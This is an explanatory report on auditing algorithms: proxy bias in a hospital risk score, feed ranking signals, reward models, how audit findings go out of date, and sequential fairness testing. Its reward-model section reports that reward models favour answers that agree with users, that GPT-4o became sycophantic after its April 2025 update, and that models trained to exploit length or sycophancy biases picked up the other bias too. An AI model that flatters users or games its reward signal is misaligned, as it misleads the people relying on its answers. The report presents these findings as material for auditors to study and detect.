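The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training outcome, along with health records from a large academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

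The algorithm, which did not use race, took a year of insurance claims (including diagnoses, medications and costs) and predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

| Patients with equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Actual cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
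| Actual cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, so the algorithm predicted its training outcome about equally well for both groups. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

Cost understated Black patients' illness because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to worse relations between Black patients and their doctors.

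A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers also compared blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia. On all of these, Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score.

To see how much this affected who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows the size of the gap, but a better algorithm would probably not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody could have known when the algorithm scored them.

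The researchers then built three new models from the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one was trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Training outcome | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
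| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An auditor who checked only predictive accuracy might have accepted any of the three models. Each selected patients with high costs and many conditions, but the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. An operator that cites human review in response to such a finding should therefore have to show how much the reviewers change.

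The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index of predicted health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They tested this change on existing data and hoped to use what they learned in a later version. The scores are more than ten years old, so the figures apply to the algorithm at that time, not to what hospitals use today.

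### Later work on choosing what to predict

If the proxy is wrong, giving the model more information can make the decisions worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this with scores that help US judges decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. The scores are meant to predict future crime, but the models learn to predict future arrests because nobody has a complete record of crimes.

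Suppose two people each had two arrests last year. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a fifth in the second's, so the first person committed about 4 offences and the second about 10. Suppose also that the average in both places is 4 and that people tend to move halfway back to the average each year. Next year, the first person will commit about 4 offences and have 2 arrests, while the second will commit about 7 and have 1.4 arrests.

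A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, and so will rank that person as the greater risk, even though the second will commit more crimes. A model without the neighbourhood will give both people equal scores, which is less wrong.

More generally, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the designer should leave out a signal if it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the intended outcome in the other, with the other signals held fixed. The proof assumes that the signal enters the prediction linearly. If the proxy differs from the intended outcome only by random error, extra signals generally help.

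This means an auditor can't justify keeping a signal just because a removal test shows that the model predicts its training outcome less accurately without it. The rule is hard to apply, though, because it depends on an outcome that auditors often can't observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real arrest records for 25,918 cases but had to simulate the offences.

An auditor who has data on several candidate outcomes can compare them before anyone trains the final model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) does this with an index based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the index differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients when the outcome was total cost, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero when the outcome was chronic conditions.

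### How much weight each proxy deserves

A feed combines many proxies, so its designers have to decide how much to trust each one. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) evaluates each signal by three properties. It uses a mathematical model in which two creators compete for one user's attention and the platform ranks them by a weighted sum of predictions.

| Property | Meaning | Best weight for users | Best weight for creators |
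|---|---|---|---|
| Value-faithfulness | How much more often the user takes the action on the better post | Rises | Rises |
| Noisiness | How much the prediction varies with the data used to train it | Falls | Can rise or fall |
| Strategy-robustness | How costly it is for a creator to attract the action by manipulation | Stays the same | Rises |

The last two columns show what happens to the best weight as each property increases. (For creators, these results come from simulated examples.) The main result is a formula for the weights that most often put the better post first:

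weight of a signal ∝ value-faithfulness / variance of its prediction

Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1. Shares distinguish good posts from bad ones twice as well, with a value-faithfulness of 2, but they are rare and hard to predict, so their variance is 8. The best weights are value-faithfulness divided by variance, which gives 1 for clicks and 0.25 for shares. In the model, these weights put the better post first 81% of the time. Weights of 1 and 2, based on value-faithfulness alone, do so 73% of the time. A low weight on a signal that clearly reflects value may therefore be correct, and an auditor should ask how well the operator can predict that signal before criticising the weight.

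In the model, gaming makes no difference to users because both creators put equal effort into manipulation, so their efforts cancel out, and the posts themselves get no better or worse. But real creators may change what they publish. Milli and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook document in which political parties in the EU complained that a change to the feed had forced them to be more negative. If that happens, users are worse off too, so even auditors who care only about users should check how easily creators can game a signal.

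The formula also assumes that the prediction errors for different signals are uncorrelated. When signals overlap, the platform would have to account for the correlations.

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They treated the love reaction as a sign that someone valued a link, and estimated the value-faithfulness of the other reactions from each one's correlation with love. They used each month's data to set the weights for ranking the next month's most-viewed links. The formula's weights produced more user value, by this definition, than weights based on value-faithfulness alone or Facebook's reaction weights at the time. The top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, although the formula did not optimize for either.

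No user saw these rankings, and the result depends on treating love reactions as a measure of value. An accurate report of an earthquake can be worth reading and still get mostly sad reactions. An operator could use the same method with survey answers in place of love reactions.

### What X promotes and what its users say they value

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the posts X promotes with what its users say matters to them. In September and October 2024, the Stanford-led team recruited 715 active US users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how important they found 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. They also installed a browser extension that recorded their ranked "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts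 they follow.

A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in X's ranked feed. For each user, they calculated the rank correlation between how important the user considered each value and how strongly X promoted it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched, −1 that one was the reverse of the other, and 0 that they were unrelated.

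Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values X promoted. X was more likely to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and less likely to promote posts about caring for others. The next table gives the results by party, along with those for posts that participants liked, reposted or replied to.

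| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

These correlations are fairly weak. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation with the values X promoted was again negative for Democrats, at −0.199, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037. The evidence that X promotes posts at odds with users' values is therefore much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

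Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the difference. People often reply to posts because they object to them, and X's 2023 weights were far higher for a predicted reply than for a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, X's model could treat the arguments as interest and show them more such posts. But this part of the study had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs an experimental test.

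Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support this, since likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched users' values. The study also covers only posts from accounts that people follow, in the 2024 feed. X has since replaced its ranking model and cut the reply weight.

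An auditor inside X could test the reply weight more directly. They could take posts with equally high scores, some due mainly to predicted replies and others to predicted likes, and ask viewers which ones they were glad to see. If viewers were consistently less happy with the posts that relied on replies, the reply weight would be too high for a feed meant to satisfy them.

### What reward models reward

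In the training of language models, a reward model serves as the scoring rule. A company asks people which of two answers they prefer, and trains the reward model on many such choices to give any answer a single score. It then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula, which applies the logistic function to the difference between two answers' scores. Auditors use the same formula to estimate a feed's weights from the order of posts. If one answer scores one point more than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 73%.

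A reward model has no list of signals and weights to inspect, because it scores the whole answer. It may have learned to reward accuracy, but it may also reward features people tend to like, such as length, neat formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user. The auditor has to find out which of these affect the score.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how far five reward models favour answers that agree with the user, a bias known as sycophancy. The researchers excluded questions that a reward model had got wrong before the user made any suggestion, since following a hint could be reasonable in those cases. They counted agreement with correct and incorrect suggestions separately. All five models showed statistically significant sycophancy, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. A language model trained to maximise such a reward model's scores may start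 flattering people, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did after an update in 2025.

The data can also contain shortcuts that a model could learn. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a human-preference benchmark for simple features that distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. In the benchmark's Focus section, nine of the ten features that best identified rejected answers concerned properties such as length and formatting, not particular words. In a section that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The analysis did not involve a reward model, so it shows which shortcuts are available but not whether any model learns them.

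A preference for longer answers can be legitimate, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that scores also rise with length when the extra text contains real information. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, auditors need cases in which the longer answer is worse. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. If a reward model still scores the longer answer higher, its scores contradict the human judgements it was supposed to learn.

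Fixing one of these biases can affect another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that a language model trained to exploit only a reward model's bias toward long responses also became more sycophantic, and that one trained to exploit only the bias toward sycophancy also wrote longer responses. An auditor should therefore test for sycophancy again after a developer corrects for length.

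The equal-score test works here too. Suppose an auditor collects answers with the same reward score and asks experts to check them. The experts find that 80% of the answers that contradict the user are correct, but only 65% of those that agree with the user are. This means that agreeing with the user raises an answer's reward score. The auditor then checks how people rated the same answers. If they rated both groups equally highly, the reward model has learned their preferences accurately, and the mistake was using those preferences to represent correctness.

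### Are stated preferences a fair standard?

Those ratings are a kind of stated preference, so they give some support to the objection that the study of X checks engagement, a flawed measure of what people want, against a questionnaire that may also be flawed. People may describe themselves as they would like to be. Their general values also don't determine which posts they want to see. Someone who ranks caring above everything else may still open X to read about football.

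Asking about individual posts avoids the second problem. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking amplified posts that were hostile to people outside the author's group and that users said made them feel worse. But the researchers warn that some users might still prefer divisive posts after thinking about it. In that case, a feed that followed stated preferences would keep showing those posts.

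The choice of standard can change the order of a feed almost completely. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let X users choose which values to promote and then reordered their feeds. Across 188 feeds, Kendall's tau between the new and original orders averaged 0.06, so only about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order. Participants could tell which feed reflected their chosen values, though less reliably when they had combined several. This shows that the method works as intended, but people can recognise a feed without preferring it. Epstein told Stanford HAI that feeds of this kind might do little more than echo people's tastes.

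There is also a reasonable case for using engagement as a signal. In Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something from it. He also describes a 2019 experiment in which Facebook stopped using its predictions of quality, such as whether a post was clickbait, to rank some users' feeds. Those users ended up using Facebook less. So even an operator that cares only about long-term use can go wrong by maximising short-term engagement, and it can establish this without a survey.

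A flawed standard can still expose a bad proxy, provided the two don't share the same flaws. In the health audit, diagnoses and laboratory results were both imperfect measures of illness, but each showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. For a feed, an auditor could compare survey answers about individual posts, use of the hide button, and whether people still use the platform a year later. If all three count against a signal, people misreporting what they want is unlikely to explain the result. If they disagree, the auditor should report each result separately, because choosing between them means deciding what the feed is for.

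## What a pre-deployment check establishes and how its findings expire

Researchers found the fault in the health score only after hospitals had used it to choose patients for extra help. The equal-score test could have revealed it earlier, because the test needs only past records and the scores the system would have given them. An operator who finds a fault before release can fix it or cancel the release before the system affects anyone.

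### What a check before release does well

A check before release also allows controlled tests. The examiner can run the old and new versions on the same cases, change one signal at a time, and submit cases that would be unfair to try on real people. After release, the users, the inputs and the competing systems may all change at once, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference.

Tests on old records can overestimate how well a model will perform after release. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial, in which medical models make predictions from live patient records but nobody acts on the predictions. Across 12 tasks predicting laboratory results, the models were generally several percentage points worse at ranking patients than they had been on old records. One possible reason is that some information in the old records wasn't available to the live system when it had to make a prediction.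 *DEPLOYR* recommends using silent trial results to make the final decision on release.

A silent trial also provides the best baseline for later comparisons. Nobody has acted on the predictions, so the outcomes are the ones that would have occurred without the system. The operator can't easily measure those outcomes after release, so it should keep the test cases, scores, method and exact system version to let a later auditor repeat the check.

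A pass means only that one version of the system met certain criteria on certain cases on a certain date. Anyone who relies on it a year later is assuming that any changes since then in the system, the criteria or the cases don't matter.

### Six ways a finding can lapse

| What changes | What causes the change | Does the operator's change log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, cut-offs and later adjustments | The operator or its automatic tuner | Yes |
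| The prediction model | Retraining by the operator | Yes, but perhaps not the effect on each group |
| The people or cases that the system scores | Outside events | No |
| How people behave around the system | Users, applicants or staff adapt | No |
| The outcomes used to train and check the system | Decisions based on its scores | No |
| A model that the operator gets from a provider | The provider changes, replaces or retires it | Only if the operator learns of the change and records it |

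Operators change weights and retrain models themselves, so they know when to check again. Cook County, Illinois, estimates home values to calculate property tax. In 2021, it added a correction to its new valuation model that raised or lowered the values of homes in whole price bands, partly to stop the model from overvaluing cheaper homes. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) reports that the county's models from 2022 to 2025 did not use this correction. A finding about the 2021 values therefore might not apply to the later ones.

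Retraining can have effects that the people doing it aren't looking for. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of about 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on the 2013 records to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models until 2023. They left one set unchanged and updated the other whenever an automatic test showed that the predicted risks no longer matched the actual rates for patients as a whole. They updated the readmission model six times.

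The gaps in performance between Black and White patients, and between women and men, changed over time in both sets. Updates closed some of these gaps and widened others, because the test that triggered them considered all patients together. The choice of training data also affects fairness. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites Bilionis and colleagues, who found that patterns of fairness differed between models trained on all the data so far and models trained only on the latest batch.

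The operator may learn about the other four changes late or not at all. In early 2020, COVID-19 changed who was in hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They compared a week about three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case with a week about three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

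The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Either way, any earlier finding about how many alerts staff would have to handle was out of date. A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the model's performance in different groups of patients closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. This suggests that a change in the mix of patients can affect a model's performance as well as the number of alerts.

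People also adapt to a system. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites a study by Mejia and Parker, who looked for discrimination by ride-hailing drivers after platforms changed what drivers could see about a ride request. Earlier researchers had found discrimination when drivers received requests. Mejia and Parker no longer found it at that stage, but they did find it in cancellations after drivers had accepted. An auditor who repeated only the original test would have concluded that the problem was gone.

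A system can also change the outcomes that an auditor uses to check it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent the drop, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. An auditor who compared this result with the pre-deployment check could report a decline in accuracy even though the system was helping.

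The opposite mistake is to assume that a model is harmless because its measured accuracy hasn't fallen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that cause harm without becoming less accurate. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly even with treatment, so doctors don't treat them. The patients do badly, and the prediction looks correct even if treatment would have saved them.

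These effects carry over to the next model. Family doctors in Scotland can already see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies this as a practical problem in developing and deploying a new version. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation, based on intensive-care records, in which predictive models could impair themselves and other models. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Dr Vaid, one of the researchers, recommends that hospitals track the patients whom predictions have affected. An auditor could then examine those patients separately.

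Finally, a provider can replace the model an operator's system depends on. In October 2026, according to Facchini, Google began sending requests for its language model gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the change in its changelog but not in the model's responses. A company that had tested the older model and still requested it by name would now be using a model it had never tested.

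### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

An operator that knowingly changes a system's signals and checks it again can still miss a fault, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a version lasted about two months on average.

OpenAI trains the model to score highly on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

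The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the predicted user rating is 0.3 for the frank answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone. If OpenAI adds the user rating with a weight of 0.5, the frank answer scores 0.85 and the flattering one 0.90, so the flattering answer wins even though the main signal's weight hasn't changed.

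| Check before release | What happened with the April update | What OpenAI said it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on prepared questions | Results generally looked good, but no evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy | Add sycophancy evaluations and broaden the others |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Improve what the tests measure |
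| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Give their judgement more weight in the final decision |
| Safety evaluations | These focused mostly on harm by malicious users | Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result could therefore have come from that training even if the answers were no better for users.

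The experts were not specifically looking for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk before. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions justified holding back an update that had done well in the evaluations and the A/B test. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

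The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Through monitoring, OpenAI found within days a problem that its checks before release had missed. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so very many people could have received the faulty version in the meantime.

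In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the update's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its second, published on 2 May, it added the combined effect of several changes and the decision to release despite the testers' doubts. An auditor who read only the first account might have examined the weight on user ratings and overlooked how OpenAI decided to release the update.

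In the second account, OpenAI also promised to block releases based on expert judgement even when A/B tests looked good, to announce small updates, and in some cases to let volunteers try a version early. An auditor would want to see how OpenAI applied these promises to later releases. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither gives the detailed test results.

### How long an audit of a provider's model lasts

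OpenAI knew that it had updated GPT-4o, but a company that uses another firm's language model may not know when the model changes. Facchini tested what this means for audits by asking models from five providers to act as investors.

Facchini gave each model a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then asked whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied, which gave 216 profiles. Each model received every profile 25 times, so a run took 5,400 requests. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and, with five more pitches, in October 2026, using 248,400 requests in total.

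Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. The table shows four of the nine differences Facchini measured. Each is the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation, so 0.47 means founders from elite universities received nearly half a standard deviation more investment.

| Comparison for gpt-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
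|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female over male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of all nine differences found that the overall pattern had changed between the first two dates (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a result at least this strong would occur about once in 200 tests. But none of the nine changes was statistically significant individually when Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the units of analysis and corrected for making nine comparisons.

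It's also unclear how much such results vary from one run to the next, because Facchini repeated the test of each 2026 model only once. The elite premium for gpt-4.1 barely moved in the last five weeks, which suggests its change over the year was real. But the premium for Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol's rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run.

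Facchini had kept the exact prompts from 2025, so a change in wording can't explain the results for gpt-4.1. But the 2025 records don't show which model actually answered, so nobody can tell from them whether OpenAI changed how it ran the same model or served a different model under the same name.

The models that replaced the other three also gave different results. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave them €30,435 more on average when it did invest. For its successor, the gap in funding decisions was 33 points, but the gap in average amounts among funded founders was only €9,403. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would have reported that the gap had fallen by about 70%, although founders from elite universities now had a much larger advantage in getting funded.

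The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities received more on average in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October 2026, the premium was positive and statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. (Facchini does not claim the premium is unfair, since education may be a legitimate reason to invest.) A company could reasonably expect the next model to favour elite universities too, but it shouldn't rely on the old estimate of the premium's size.

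Providers also give so little notice before retiring a model that an annual audit can describe one they withdrew months earlier. Facchini examined public documents from the five providers and the company that hosted DeepSeek's model, and found that none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral state that they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but each gave three months for the model in the test. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google states no minimum for its stable versions.

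On this evidence, a company can rely on the measured size of a bias only while it uses the same model, and even then with some caution. Facchini recommends recording which model answered each request and starting a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the model's recorded version. These steps might not have revealed the change in gpt-4.1, which kept the same name. According to OpenAI's documentation, infrastructure changes, made a few times a year, can alter the output of the same model. The company would therefore also have to repeat some tests even when it had received no notice.

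Facchini developed the explanation after seeing the results from the first two dates, so those results can't count as an independent test of it. The experiment also covers only one kind of decision.

### A valuation that stood still while prices moved

In Cook County, a finding about fairness could become outdated even if neither the model nor its output changed, because house prices keep moving between revaluations. The county revalues a third of its territory each year and normally keeps each home's assessed value fixed until the next revaluation of its area.

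Suppose a county values a cheap house at $120,000 when it would sell for $100,000, and an expensive house at its market price of $400,000. The owner of the cheap house pays too much tax relative to the other owner. If the cheap house's market price rises to $120,000 and nothing else changes, the unfairness disappears. If its price then rises to $150,000, its owner pays too little.

Liu measured this kind of unfairness by comparing the county's values with actual sale prices. The measure is a slope that shows how the logarithm of the value-to-price ratio changes as the logarithm of price rises. A slope of zero means the county values cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their price, and a negative slope means it overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones. The last column converts each slope into the gap between a $200,000 home and a $543,000 home.

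| Area and values | Slope | How much higher the cheaper home's value is, relative to price |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, old system, 2018 | −0.45 | 57% |
| Chicago, new model, 2021 | −0.21 | 23% |
| Chicago, new model without the 2021 correction, 2024 | −0.29 | 34% |
| Southern suburbs, 2017 values when new | −0.46 | 58% |
| Southern suburbs, 2017 values before the 2020 revaluation | −0.38 | 46% |
| Southern suburbs, existing values on 2023 sales | −0.39 | 48% |
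| Southern suburbs, new model's values on 2023 sales | −0.43 | 54% |

The county introduced its new machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu estimated its effect in Chicago using 176,567 home sales from 2018 to 2022 and a method called difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in Chicago's slope with the change over the same period in areas the new model had not yet revalued. By this estimate, the new model raised Chicago's slope by 0.216, which removed about half of the earlier unfairness, and the improvement lasted through the two years Liu examined.

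In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 while the 2017 values remained in force. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth, so the old values for cheap homes became less excessive without any action by the county. Price changes can therefore make a finding of unfairness out of date, just as they can a finding of fairness.

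The new model introduced there in 2023 made no detectable difference to the slope, with estimated effects ranging from −0.029 to 0.007 depending on the comparison. Rising prices had already corrected part of the problem, but price growth in the cheapest neighbourhoods then fell from 19% in 2022 to 4% in 2023. The model had set values at roughly the level each neighbourhood's prices had reached, which left them too high where prices had been rising fastest.

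An auditor who examined the new system only in Chicago in 2021 would have reported a large improvement, while one who examined only the southern suburbs in 2023 would have reported none. Both could have measured correctly and still drawn the wrong general conclusion about the model. The new system also brought little improvement in the northern suburbs, but the old values there were already fairly accurate.

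The study compares only three areas, so the statistical evidence is weaker than the number of sales suggests. With a test designed for so few areas, the p-value for Chicago's improvement is 0.03 after adjusting for the racial make-up of neighbourhoods and 0.08 without that adjustment. The county also changed its data and procedures along with the model, so Liu can't say how much of the improvement came from the model itself. Even a perfect set of values would have a somewhat negative slope, because a home that happens to sell unusually cheaply looks overvalued.

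Liu's results imply that a finding about fixed values holds until the prices of cheap and expensive homes start to move at different rates. That could take several years in a steady market but much less time in a boom. Liu suggests that assessors use new sales to track the ratio of value to price in each part of the market, and start a full audit when the ratios diverge. Liu has not shown that this works better than auditing at fixed intervals.

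Both papers give an auditor good reason to state the date and version that a finding covers, and the changes that would require a new check. Neither supports a standard period of validity, such as six months or a year, because Facchini's evidence covers 13 months of one simulated task and Liu's comes from a single county. Both papers date from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check or repeat them.

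## Testing the same system repeatedly without false conclusions

If findings expire, the auditor has to test again, and each new test is another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose an auditor compares a lender's approval rates for two groups of applicants every month for a year. Each test is at the 5% level, so if the lender treats the groups alike, the test still has a 5% chance of reporting a gap. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is

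1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

Over two years, it rises to 71%.

The same thing happens if the auditor keeps adding cases to one growing sample and recalculates the p-value each time. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that an auditor who does this indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

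### Dividing the level among the tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twelve tests in a year, each one uses a level of 5%/12, or about 0.42%, and the chance of any false alarm that year is at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent.

The correction makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the lender approves about half of all applicants, and the auditor samples 1,570 people from each group every month. An uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 5 percentage points. With the correction, the chance falls to 47%. To get back to 80%, the auditor would need about 2,750 people from each group every month, or 75% more.

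If the gap lasts, the auditor can test for it again, and the corrected tests have an 85% chance of detecting it within three months. So the correction mostly delays the discovery of a lasting fault, but the corrected tests will often miss one that lasts only a month.

The auditor also has to know the number of tests in advance. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) tried a version for audits with no planned end, which starts at a significance level of 2.5% and halves it with each further test. By the twelfth test, the level is about 0.0012%, and the auditor in the example would have a 6% chance of detecting the 5-point gap. On credit and census data, this version was slow to detect unfair models. Uncorrected tests were sometimes faster, but only at settings where they also raised false alarms about fair models more than half the time.

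### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues proposed that auditors use a method called testing by betting, in which the auditor bets imaginary money that the system is unfair. The audit goes like this:

1. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm.
2. Before seeing the next pair of cases, one from each group, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the first group will get the higher result, and a negative stake is a bet on the second.
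3. The auditor looks at the two results, Y₀ and Y₁, which might be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.
4. The auditor multiplies the current wealth by 1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁).
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the auditor raises an alarm. Otherwise, the auditor goes back to step 2.

After t pairs, the wealth K is

K_t = K_(t−1) × [1 + λ_t(Y₀ − Y₁)]

If both groups have the same average result, the multiplier averages exactly 1 for any stake, so the auditor can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm:

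P(K_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

At α = 5%, the auditor raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20. Suppose the auditor stops at that point. In a fair game, no stopping rule can raise the average final wealth above 1. If a fraction p of such audits ended at 20 or more, they would contribute at least 20p to that average, so p can't be more than 1/20, or 5%.

Unlike with an ordinary p-value, the auditor can therefore check the wealth after every case and stop or carry on for any reason, including the results so far.

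Here is the start of an invented audit with a stake of 0.2 on every pair.

| Pair | Who gets the loan | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First group's applicant only | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Both | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | First group's applicant only | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Second group's applicant only | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | First group's applicant only | 1.2 | 1.38 |

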